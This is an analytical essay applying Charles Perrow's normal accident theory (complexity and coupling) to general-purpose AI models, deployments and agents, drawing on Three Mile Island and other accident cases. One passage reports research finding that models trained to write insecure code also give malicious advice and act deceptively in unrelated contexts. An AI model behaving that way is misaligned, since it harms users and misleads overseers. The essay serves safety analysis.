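# Whether a general-purpose AI model has one position on Perrow's chart or many

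## Perrow's chart and the AI terms needed to use it

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have accidents that nobody involved could have foreseen. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began work on it in 1979, when he received a request for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012). The full theory appeared in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, expanded in 1999). Perrow traced such accidents mainly to how a system's parts connect, and less to bad parts or careless people. He judged each technology on two scales, how complex its interactions are and how tight its coupling is, and plotted the results on a chart with about two dozen entries, from nuclear plants and dams to universities and the post office.

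A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build the same one into thousands of different products. Whether it has one position on Perrow's chart, many, or none depends on what the chart's two scales measure and which part of an AI product "model" refers to.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started but delivered no water because the valves in their path were closed. According to Dick Piccard's course notes, *Book Review Normal Accidents* (2011), the valves had stayed shut since maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown they were closed.

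Heat built up in the reactor, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered only the command to close. The plant also had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core. A gauge had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operators instead judged the water level by the level in a connected tank. When that level rose, they cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and the core overheated. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the operators opened the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and isolated the stuck one at 2.3 hours. The core partly melted, though the NRC reports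 no detectable effect on anyone's health.

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The NRC's bulletin, issued eight days after the accident, lists six possible failures, including the operators' early cut in cooling water. Perrow treated that cut as a consequence rather than a failure, because the operators had acted correctly on a misleading reading. So the count depends partly on whether a reasonable mistake is a failure.

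### The two axes

Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in sequences that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand while they happen. Linear interactions are the opposite, but they include some unplanned events as well as the planned production sequence. For example, *Normal Accidents* does not treat a crane dropping its load on a boiler as a complex interaction, because the operator can see at once what has happened and what will follow.

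Coupling is tight when there is little slack, delay or substitution between parts, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. Loose coupling leaves room to wait, improvise or work around the trouble. Perrow broke both ideas down into properties that an observer can look for. Slightly reworded from *Accidents, Normal*, they are:

| Axis | Complex or tight end | Linear or loose end |
|---|---|---|
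| Interactions | Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts stand apart |
| Interactions | Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interactions | Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Interactions | Few substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Interactions | Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Interactions | Many controls that affect one another | Separate controls, one purpose each |
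| Interactions | Indirect information | Direct information |
| Interactions | Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |
| Coupling | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Coupling | Fixed order of steps | Changeable order of steps |
| Coupling | One way to reach the goal | Several ways to reach the goal |
| Coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment or people | Slack in all of these |
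| Coupling | Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups that turn up by luck |
| Coupling | Few substitutes, all planned | Substitutes found on the spot |

A common-mode connection is a part that serves several others, so its failure affects all of them. Piccard's example is a heat exchanger that moves heat from one subsystem to another. When it fails, both subsystems malfunction and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Designers accept this because the exchanger saves fuel. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late step to warm an earlier one has a feedback loop for the same reason. The missing water gauge at Three Mile Island is a case of indirect information. Limited understanding is common where a process transforms its materials, as a chemical reaction does, and engineers know that the process works but not always why.

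Two parts can be connected just because they are close together. *Normal Accidents* describes the case of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, whose blueprints would not have shown a link between cargo and engine. The ship scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, which tore its hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

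The last two properties on the coupling axis are the least obvious. Every sensible design has backups, but a tightly coupled system has almost none beyond the planned ones, because the process leaves no time or room to invent others. Coupling can also vary within one organisation. Piccard points out that the courses in a university major follow a fairly strict order, while students can take their general requirements in almost any order.

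The two axes are not wholly independent. Substitution appears on both lists, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that tight coupling itself leads to complex interactions. Still, Perrow found examples of every combination, which is some reason to treat the axes separately.

Both axes are matters of degree. Linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems, and in Piccard's summary the systems prone to unforeseeable accidents are those with perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions instead of 99. A position on the chart is a pair of judgements, not measurements, and Perrow reached his by argument from the properties. He judged mining loosely coupled because miners can seal off an affected area and change the order of work for a time. He placed it as less loose than universities because some mining processes cannot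 wait and the site itself reduces the slack. He judged its interactions a little more complex than linear because gas and pressure move through shafts and tunnels in ways that no one can fully predict.

### The four cells

Dividing each axis in the middle gives four cells. A dam has linear interactions and tight coupling. Engineers can understand a failure in one part, but they may be unable to stop it from causing other parts to fail. A nuclear plant has complex interactions and tight coupling, the combination in which Perrow expected accidents like Three Mile Island. An assembly line has linear interactions and loose coupling. A breakdown in the middle does not combine surprisingly with one near the end, and a manufacturer can usually switch materials, methods or suppliers. A university has complex interactions and loose coupling. Its parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, but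 another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Researchers dispute several of these placements, and Perrow did not regard them as permanent. In his account, air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled as separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft out of one another's way. A position can also change within hours. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, anxious to catch a high tide, took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed, met fishing boats, turned too late and spilled 100,000 tons of oil. In Perrow's reading, the pressure to arrive on time had brought the ship closer to hazards and used up its slack, which moved it towards the nuclear plant's cell on the chart.

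### System accidents and component failure accidents

The clearer name for Perrow's "normal accident" is "system accident". In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several parts fail in an expected sequence. The number of failures does not distinguish the two, so ten parts that fail one after another, each for a reason an engineer could have foreseen, still make a component failure accident.

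"Normal" refers to the nature of the system, not to how often accidents happen. Piccard reports Perrow's estimate that the American nuclear industry produces some 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth of these describe accidents, and the rest describe smaller incidents. Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents are system accidents, which is between 15 and 30 a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

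Not every disaster in the complex and tightly coupled cell is a system accident. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima, because in a system accident everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. Fukushima's operating company had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He wrote that complexity and coupling made matters worse there but were not the cause. This requirement makes the theory harder to test, since an investigator who looks long enough will usually find someone who did not try hard. Dulac and colleagues point out that a definition based on failures also leaves out accidents in which the parts all work as intended but interact unsafely.

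In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow proposed that society abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely so that their interactions become more linear and their coupling looser. A system's position on the first chart is not enough to determine which remedy fits. Perrow's book, as Piccard describes it, sorts technologies on a second chart that sets catastrophic potential against the cost of alternatives. That chart places nuclear power among the technologies to abandon and chemical plants, which share its cell on the first chart, among those to tolerate and improve.

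Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy as if it were the only engineering answer. They agree that redundancy adds complexity, but designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system, or separate its parts. They can also protect people without listing every possible failure, as when a ship carries lifeboats. This is a fair objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but a weaker one to the remedy of redesign, which involves much the same measures. Perrow later recommended building systems from modules, so that a failure in one does not spread and engineers can test each separately.

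### From trained weights to a working product

In an invented example, a developer trains a general-purpose AI model on a large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and further training gets it to follow instructions. The finished model consists of these weights and the fixed calculation that uses them to turn input text into output text. By itself, the model cannot open a customer's account, send an email or recall yesterday's conversation.

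A freight company wants the model to answer complaints about lost parcels. The company's engineers write software that puts the company's instructions in front of each complaint, fetches the tracking record, passes the model's refund requests to the payment system, and checks each reply before the customer sees it. This software is the scaffold (some sources say "harness"). The model's developer may supply part of it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter is still part of the scaffold because it runs outside the model.

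A deployment is the model with its scaffold, tools and permissions, as one operator has set it up for one use. The freight company's deployment can read tracking records and pay refunds of up to 50 dollars. A law firm uses the same model to summarise contracts and gives it no tools. This is a second deployment, even though the model's weights are identical in both.

An integrated system is a deployment together with the people, organisation and machinery that it acts on and that act on it. The refund desk, for example, interacts with customers who learn which complaints get paid, clerks who take the disputed cases, a warehouse whose scanners sometimes misread a label, and a bank that moves the money. The system's boundary is partly a matter of choice, since an investigator could reasonably include the bank or leave it out.

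At first a clerk approves every refund. Later the freight company drops that step, and the model checks the record, pays the customer, reorders the goods and writes the apology in a single run. The deployment is now an agent, because the model takes a series of actions through tools without a person approving each one. An agent is therefore a kind of deployment, not another layer around it. The company has changed a permission and some software, but not the model's weights.

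### The question

When someone calls "the AI" complex or tightly coupled, they could be describing the model, the deployment or the integrated system. If the position on the chart belongs to the model, an assessor can judge it once, and that judgement applies wherever the weights are used, including at both the law firm and the freight company. If it belongs to the deployment, the two companies may be in different cells, and the freight company may have changed cells when it stopped requiring the clerk's approval. If it belongs to the integrated system, an assessor can't place the weights or the product on the chart without examining the clerks, the warehouse and the bank.

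## What kind of thing the chart places

Perrow's chart mixes several kinds of thing. The version in *Accidents, Normal* has installations (nuclear plants, dams), a type of vehicle (aircraft), networks (power grids, airways), whole industries (mining, marine transport), organisations (universities, the post office) and activities (space missions, "military adventures"). One entry, "nuclear weapons accidents", is a class of accident. Perrow's suggestions for later entries are just as mixed: global financial markets, depleted uranium, hospital procedures and software failures.

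The entry "DNA" refers to gene splicing, a laboratory technique, and is probably the closest thing on the chart to a general-purpose component. *Normal Accidents* describes how scientists use enzymes to cut up DNA, join the pieces to a carrier, and insert the result into a host organism, where it multiplies. They can do this with many genes and many hosts, yet the technique has one point on the chart. Perrow worried about what might happen outside the laboratory. People know very little about how a new human-made material will behave in a new ecological niche, and can't easily trace any harm back to its source. So the entry seems to cover both the technique and the surroundings its products might reach.

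Some entries contain others. Perrow places aircraft separately from the airways they fly in, nuclear plants separately from the power grids they feed, and assembly-line production separately from "most manufacturing". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book on a US government patient safety site, splits health care in a similar way. Many health care organisations would count as complex, but only hospitals as tightly coupled. Perrow's separate placements suggest that the position of a large system does not cover everything inside it.

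Each entry is also a type, and its members can differ. According to Piccard's *Book Review*, Perrow thought it very likely that engineers could design nuclear plants somewhat less complex and less tightly coupled than the usual American ones. The dominant American designs are enlarged submarine reactors, which had to be light and responsive. *Accidents, Normal* mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving, though far less efficient. But in any design of power reactor, the fission products go on giving off heat after shutdown, on much the same timetable. The plant has to remove that heat for days and cannot put off doing so.

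### Parts, units and subsystems

Perrow described a system at four levels: parts, units made of several parts, subsystems made of several units, and the whole system. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve was a part and the primary cooling system was a subsystem. He called damage an incident if it stayed within a part or a unit, and an accident if it reached a subsystem or the whole system. A system accident therefore has to reach at least a subsystem, and it also has to come from failures interacting unexpectedly. Perrow said the tendency for failures to interact this way belongs to the system, "not a part or an operator".

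Perrow's components include design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment, so a rulebook can be a component just as a valve can.

An example in *Normal Accidents* shows why the tendency belongs to the system. The warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, indicated a Soviet missile attack, and bomber crews started their engines before NORAD established, within three minutes, that the alarm was false. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers eventually found a defective 46-cent chip in a device that passed messages to the command posts. The device continually sent test messages to confirm that the line was open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip changed the zero to a two. NORAD also had no monitor to show what the device was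 sending. It then changed the format of the test messages and installed monitors. Neither step made the chip more reliable, but a bad chip could no longer turn a routine test into a report of an attack.

Perrow applied the same ideas at very different scales. One example is a single person's bad morning, in which coffee, a loaned key, the buses and a generator turn out to be linked. Another is the dioxin contamination of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. *Accidents, Normal* treats the contamination as a simple component failure accident. But the organisations responsible then fought over its cause, its risks and the clean-up, and their failures set off further failures. Drawing on a study by Lee Clarke, Perrow concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. The same episode was therefore a component failure accident in the building and something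 close to a system accident among the agencies.

An accident can also reveal that the system was larger than anyone had assumed. Perrow called this an "eco-system accident". A dam is one of his standard examples of a linear system, but reservoirs can cause earthquakes. When the Koyna dam in India was filling, an earthquake cracked it and killed 177 people. A dam's position on the chart therefore depends on how much of its surroundings an engineer counts as part of the system. The interactions are linear if the system is only the wall and its gates, but including the rock under the reservoir adds at least one interaction that nobody planned.

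### Whether a component can have a position

Perrow judged the complexity of components as well as whole systems. In *Accidents, Normal*, he remarks that the jet engine is "less complex and more linear" than the piston engine. An engine is a component of an aircraft, and he compares the two engines without mentioning any particular aircraft. His comparison is at odds with the argument that a component can't have a position on the chart because complexity belongs only to the system.

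The remark is one sentence in brackets. It ranks two engines without giving either a point on the chart, and it does not mention coupling. So it suggests little more than that Perrow saw nothing wrong with rating a component on the interaction axis.

His comment about engines is consistent with his claim about systems, because a thing can be both a component and a system. Perrow wrote that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex. A system is called linear if it has fewer complex interactions and complex if it has more. An engine can be judged this way because it has many parts that affect one another, while a single bolt has no interactions that would matter to most investigators.

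Peter Ladkin, in a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aviation accidents, suggests that a system may have no indivisible components. People pick out subsystems by causality, origin or habit, and Ladkin argues that this choice determines whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure. He discusses the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. US investigators concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because a secondary valve in its power control unit jammed and made the primary valve travel too far, though some in the industry doubted that the evidence was strong enough. This is a component failure if the control unit counts as one part, but an interaction failure if each valve counts as a part, since the valves affected each other in a way the designers did not intend. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note on an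 aviation example, makes the related point that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, so that even a bad interaction can become a component failure.

This makes it hard to sort accidents cleanly into Perrow's two classes. But if investigators choose where one component ends and another begins, being a component can't disqualify something from having a position on the chart.

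A component's coupling is harder to judge than its complexity. An engineer can ask how much slack there is between the parts of an engine, but coupling also depends on the aircraft the engine is in. After the engine stops, the aircraft's height determines how long the crew can wait, and something can take over only if the aircraft has a second engine. This may be why Perrow compared engines on only one axis, though he did not give a reason.

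### Positions that move

Perrow thought that many technologies started out complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of these later became more linear, more loosely coupled, or both. His usual example is air traffic control, with its separation rules and narrow routes.

Adding something to a system can move it toward the complex end of the chart. Project Mercury, the early American space programme, put single astronauts into orbit. According to *Normal Accidents*, much of the complexity that could cause an emergency came from keeping them alive and getting them back. Some people argued at the time that sending only instruments would be safer and cheaper. The chart has one entry for space missions, but the same rocket would presumably have been more linear without a crew.

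Coupling can even change during an accident. Piccard puts all four failures at Three Mile Island within the first 13 seconds, when the operators had no time to improvise. Later they kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool the core. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally. Perrow still judged the plant tightly coupled, because such improvised substitutes are rare there. A position on the chart is therefore a judgement about what is typical of a system over some period, and it may not fit a single hour.

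### Air traffic control and aircraft carriers

Researchers also disagree about where a system belongs on the chart in the same period. One group studies "high reliability organisations", which do hazardous work with very few accidents. Its examples include two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. If these are complex and tightly coupled, they are counterexamples to Perrow's theory, because they show that systems in his most dangerous cell can be safe.

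Dulac and colleagues reply that neither example belongs in that cell. The designers of air traffic control divided the airspace into sectors, and each flight into phases, with few interactions between them. Controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next under strict limits, and keep them far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Dulac and colleagues consider carrier operations much simpler, and add that in peacetime the crew can delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather. They also quote the high reliability researchers' own statement that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which does not fit Perrow's idea of interactions that nobody can fully understand.

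Dulac and colleagues make a stronger case on coupling than on complexity. Anyone can check the distance between aircraft or whether a crew may postpone a landing. Technical knowledge is a less reliable sign of linear interactions, because people who understand every piece of equipment may still be surprised by what happens when several pieces fail together. Dulac and colleagues also go further than Perrow, who thought that separation rules had loosened air traffic control somewhat. They deny that it is tightly coupled at all. Perrow's theory has no threshold for tight coupling that would settle the disagreement.

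Their reply could also make the theory impossible to refute. If a researcher moves every safe system out of the dangerous cell, no safe system will ever count against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues mostly avoid this because they argue from design features rather than safety records. They even say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, which they attribute to the difficulty of landing a plane on a ship.

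Dulac and colleagues' argument about carriers applies only to peacetime. In war, the crew must balance safety against the speed of operations and can't postpone flights as easily. The ship and its aircraft are the same, but the slack that made the coupling loose may be gone. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accident rates in war and peace, so it is unknown whether this change of position on the chart leads to more accidents.

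### Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Perrow placed the points on the chart by his own judgement, and agreed measurements might settle some of these disputes. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, cites Andrew Hopkins's complaint that the theory has ill-defined concepts and no criteria for measuring either variable. Sammarco knew of only one earlier attempt to quantify the theory, F. G. Wolf's doctoral dissertation on oil refineries (2000).

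Wolf described a refinery as a set of processing units, links and nodes. The links are pipes, and the nodes are the points where pipes and units connect and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used the number of each, along with knowledge of how refining works, to calculate an index that represents the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Sammarco reports that, in Wolf's study, refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

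This is the best evidence here that the two variables predict real accidents, but the index works only for refineries. It probably rises with the size of the plant, since it depends on the number of units and pipes. A large refinery also has more places to leak, so a fair test would have to separate the effects of size and complexity.

Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), wanted a measure for computer systems. His test case was the lighting control for one office. It uses five sensors to detect such things as motion and daylight, and it adjusts two groups of lights to suit whether the room is occupied. Sammarco turned the system's requirements into a graph in which each variable is a node and each arrow represents a dependency between two variables. He then looked for features of the graph that correspond to Perrow's properties:

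| Perrow's property | Example of what Sammarco counted |
|---|---|
| Interconnected subsystems | Independent paths through the graph |
| Common-mode connections | Arrows leaving a node |
| Many controls that affect one another | Arrows entering a node |

In his illustrations, a simple chain of four nodes has one independent path, while a branching graph with four nodes has five. The 15 measures he defined cover only these three properties, which all come from the interaction axis, so the study did not measure coupling in Perrow's sense.

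Thirty-two volunteers from NIOSH then carried out three sets of typical tasks on a simulation of the lighting control. Each person used two versions, one more complex than the other, and half of them started with the more complex one. They rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on a scale from 1 to 5, and observers' notes made up 30 per cent of each score. Sammarco discarded the results of four people who had given almost everything top marks when the observers' notes suggested much lower ratings.

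The remaining volunteers found the complex version much less predictable, giving it median scores of 2.4 to 2.7 across the three sets of tasks, compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the simpler version. The differences in observability and usability were smaller but also statistically significant. Five of the 15 measures had correlations above Sammarco's threshold of 0.25. A count of independent paths had the strongest correlation, at 0.54.

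These results link some of Perrow's properties to user confusion, which can lead to accidents, but the study did not record any accidents. It tested one fairly harmless system, mostly on technical staff. Sammarco acknowledges that the measures alone cannot predict outcomes and may not be useful for other systems. His method also needs written requirements from which to draw the graph. The freight company's engineers could write these for their refund software, but not for the model's billions of weights, which came from training.

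Both studies also rated systems much smaller than most entries on Perrow's chart. Wolf gave individual refineries their own values, and Sammarco compared two versions of one office's lighting control. Wolf and Sammarco each had to choose a particular system and decide where it ended before they could measure the variables.

### What the theory allows

Perrow's theory doesn't restrict positions to whole plants or industries. The freight company's deployment could have one position and the refund desk around it another, just as aircraft and airways do. The deployment's position could change when the company stops requiring a clerk's approval, because that step let the process pause.

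The jet engine is a precedent for calling one AI model's internal interactions more complex than another's. But complexity is only one axis of the chart, and a position also requires a judgement about coupling. Anyone who claims that a model has a position must therefore explain what slack, delay or substitution could mean for a set of weights that nobody has yet built into a product.

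## The argument that a model has one position

Some writers already show AI as a single point on Perrow's chart. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, drew a simplified version with four of its entries (nuclear plants, universities, manufacturing and rail transport) and added "Current AI" and "Future AI Models". They describe current AI as highly complex but not tightly coupled, which puts it in the same cell as universities. They expect future AI to be both complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant, because different algorithms will interact directly. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine essay, also gives AI one position, but next to nuclear plants, space missions and DNA sequencing. Both sources therefore treat AI as complex, but they disagree about whether it is already tightly coupled.

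Neither claims that a particular set of weights has a position. "Current AI" is a type, like "aircraft" on Perrow's chart, and Bianchi and colleagues' examples include translation programs, voice assistants and self-driving cars. They were extending earlier work such as Matthijs Maas's 2018 paper on normal accidents in AI. But much of their case for calling AI complex is about models. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, most of which are weights. Its output is hard to control, and its inner workings are even harder to understand. If that is what makes AI complex, any system that uses the model should have that complexity.

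Their other main example is machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling each word as a noun or verb, choosing words in the new language, and adding the right endings. Each step had its own checks, so engineers could catch an error before it reached the next step. A single neural network now does the whole job without these checks.

Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's axes. The first is availability. Few people can get what they need to build a reactor or a dam, but many can download an AI model and run it on ordinary hardware, so failures can start anywhere in the world. The second is incompleteness. Engineers expect a nuclear plant to work reliably under normal conditions, but they accept AI systems that work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and a model that works in one setting may not work in another.

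Both properties help in judging risk, but not in placing a model on the chart. Availability is about how many systems contain the model, not how the parts of any one system connect. Incompleteness is mostly about how often a part fails, and Perrow already assumed that every part can fail. A model that works in one setting but not in another also gives us reason to doubt that one judgement could cover all its uses.

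### The argument from opacity

The best case for a single position starts from how little anyone understands about large models. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Limited understanding is a mark of complex interactions.
2. People understand a large model poorly in every use.
3. A system is at least as complex as its least understood part.
4. Therefore, a model has a fixed place on the interaction axis, and no system that contains it can be more linear than that.

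Bianchi and colleagues rely on something like the first two premises, though they do not set out their reasoning in this form. The conclusion is only about interactions and does not address coupling.

### What limited understanding shows

The first premise comes from Perrow, who listed limited understanding as one of eight marks of complexity. *Normal Accidents* gives an example from a chemical plant. During start-up, the operators had to reduce the pressure of the fuel gas, and they judged how far to reduce it by watching the process temperature. After a catastrophic failure, an engineer at the plant explained that this method did not work at every pressure. When there was more fuel than the air supply could burn, the excess passed through unburned and left the temperature unchanged, so the operators could easily misjudge the pressure. Other things had also gone wrong, including stuck louvers,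 but the gap in understanding mattered because the operators relied on the temperature to control the pressure.

Size is not one of Perrow's eight marks of complex interactions. He wrote that the production of fighter planes is "anything but simple, though it is linear". He also classed universities as complex, although they lack sophisticated technology and many stages of production. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters alone are therefore not evidence of complex interactions.

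Some of the other marks support the argument better. The same weights can help translate a letter and write a program, which resembles a common-mode connection, and engineers can't easily divide them into separate subsystems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites evidence that AI systems which produce insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated contexts. Nobody designed this link. The paper also notes that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, which earlier, smaller models with much the same structure could not.

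These findings are about models themselves, so they support the view that a model's internal interactions are complex. But Kolt and colleagues use a broader idea of complexity than Perrow's. They take it from the economist Herbert Simon, who called a system complex if the properties of the whole are not trivial to work out from its parts. Some of the features they describe also depend on the world outside the model. For example, an algorithm's predictions of house prices can influence real prices, which then influence its later predictions. This is a feedback loop in Perrow's sense, but it runs through the housing market and would disappear if nobody acted on the predictions.

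### Whether people understand a model poorly in every use

There is good evidence that even developers have a limited understanding of how their models work and what they can do. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) calls it a "common refrain among experts" that people have built AI systems whose internal mechanisms they don't fully understand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

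How well people understand a model also depends on who they are and when they study it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* describes rapid progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, but adds that new models appear regularly and research on last year's may not apply to them. Outside researchers can't closely inspect the internals of the latest models. If a developer worked out how one of its models functions, the model's place on the interaction axis would presumably change, even though its weights stayed the same.

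A user can also know what a model does without knowing why. A law firm could compare a thousand of the model's summaries with the original contracts and learn which clauses it tends to miss. The firm would still know nothing about the mechanism, and its results would be of little use to a freight company that wanted to know how the same model handles angry customers. So knowledge of the model's behaviour varies from one use to another, even though the mechanism is equally unknown wherever the same weights are used.

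For Perrow's purposes, behaviour probably matters more, because a clerk at the refund desk can often follow events as they happen without knowing how neural networks work. But the law firm's thousand contracts are a weaker guide to how the model will handle an unusual one, and accidents often begin with something unusual. Bianchi and colleagues similarly say that engineers can't interpret what a deep network will do with inputs it has not seen before. The second premise therefore holds for mechanisms everywhere, but how far it holds for behaviour depends on how familiar the inputs are.

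### An opaque part and complex interactions

The third premise, that a system is at least as complex as its least understood part, conflicts with Perrow's chart. *Normal Accidents* places motor vehicle agencies and the post office in the linear and loosely coupled cell, though both employ human clerks and nobody can trace how a clerk's brain turns a form into a decision. If the premise were true, no organisation with human staff could be linear. Perrow placed welfare agencies, which also employ clerks, towards the complex end because they have several goals instead of one. The clerks' brains are equally opaque in both kinds of agency, so the difference must come from how the work is organised.

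A post office can be linear because a clerk's thinking affects the rest of the organisation only through a few planned outputs, such as a stamp, a receipt or a refusal. The freight company could use its model the same way. The model would read each complaint and answer only "refund" or "no refund", and a clerk would check the answer against the tracking record before paying. However strange the calculation inside the model, it could produce only those two answers. A wrong answer would be a component failure, meaning the failure of one part in an expected place.

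Conversely, a part that engineers understand very well can still interact in a surprising way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a Space Shuttle mission on which a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and each control module then interpreted the sensors differently. A diode is one of the simplest electronic components, just as the faulty chip at NORAD was an ordinary 46-cent part.

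These cases show that having an opaque part is different from having complex interactions. According to *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, what matters is the complexity of the interfaces between parts. A model that answers yes or no has a very simple interface, but if a model writes free text that other software executes as commands, almost anything could pass through its interface. Not knowing what happens inside the model is a much bigger problem in the second case.

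The comparison with a clerk has limits. People have a lifetime of experience predicting other people, and a confused clerk will often stop and ask for help. A model may give a bizarre answer as fluently as a correct one. The comparison also depends on someone checking the model's output effectively. Kroll and colleagues argue that people are generally poor backups for automation because they become complacent and lose track of what is happening. In 2018, an automated Uber car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her, and the safety driver did not prevent it. A clerk who approves hundreds of correct refunds a day may stop reading the tracking records, which would leave the model's output unchecked even though the procedure has not changed.

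### What a single component can hide

Kroll and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to the phrase "one opaque part". They write that treating a large foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model) as a single component puts "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion into one component", though it may seem to reduce the interactions in a system. In machine translation, for example, replacing the separate steps with one network reduced the number of interfaces on the engineers' diagram, but the work that those steps did still had to happen somewhere. An analyst who counts only visible parts would conclude that the new system is more linear, when it may only be harder to see into.

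Human choices can disappear into a model in the same way. Kroll and colleagues describe a health care model meant to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. But far less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers missed the problem even though they had been concerned about bias. A nurse checking the scores one at a time might have missed it too, because each score could look reasonable and the error would show up only across many patients.

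This weakens the comparison with a clerk, since checking single outputs can miss a fault that shows only across many outputs. But it doesn't restore the third premise. The health care model did harm because one poor choice of measure had a fairly direct effect, which is closer to a component failure accident than to several failures interacting. The choice was harmful because of how the health system spends money, which an inspector could not have learned from the weights alone.

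Kroll and colleagues also do not conclude that a model has its own level of risk, and they criticise the habit of treating risk as a property of the model instead of its use. They use "AI system" to mean the whole deployed arrangement, including its approval processes, its purchasing decisions and the incentives of the people involved. One of their examples from aviation is a subsystem that Boeing added to the 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

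So their objection supports only part of the argument from opacity. It is a good reason to regard a model as a complex system in its own right, as an engine can be, but not to think that every product containing the model must be at least as complex.

### Coupling

A defender of the single position could try to judge a model's coupling by looking inside it, where the coupling is tight by Perrow's criteria. A neural network passes numbers through its layers in a fixed order, and no layer can start until the one before it has finished. There is also no checkpoint partway through where someone could stop an error, as there was between the steps of the older translation programs.

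But most programs, including a pocket calculator's, run through fixed steps without waiting for anyone, so this kind of coupling hardly distinguishes one model from another. It also applies only while the model calculates its output. Bianchi and colleagues mention a system that translated "Good morning" as "Attack them", which led to an innocent man's arrest. Even if the error passed straight through the program, it led to an arrest only because someone acted on the translation.

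When Bianchi and colleagues discuss coupling, they look at what engineers connect models to. In 2023 they judged that AI was not tightly coupled because "few systems pipe models together", meaning that few feed one model's output into another. They also wrote that many language applications were already chains of models, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement. Both claims are about how people have assembled products. Their example of tight coupling is a voice assistant that let children order toys without their parents' knowledge, which it could do only because it was connected to a credit card.

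They also consider a self-driving car with a language model that can operate the brakes and steering. To loosen the coupling, they suggest a confirmation screen that asks the user before the car carries out an operation. This is sensible for a change of destination but not for an emergency stop, when there is no time to wait for an answer. If the screen can loosen the coupling without changing the model's weights, coupling can't be a property of the weights.

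### After agents became common

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues described AI systems as highly specialised and unable to take on tasks they weren't designed for, but that description is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents acting with limited human oversight are increasingly capable and reliable, though they still make basic errors. Some can also make connections their designers did not plan.

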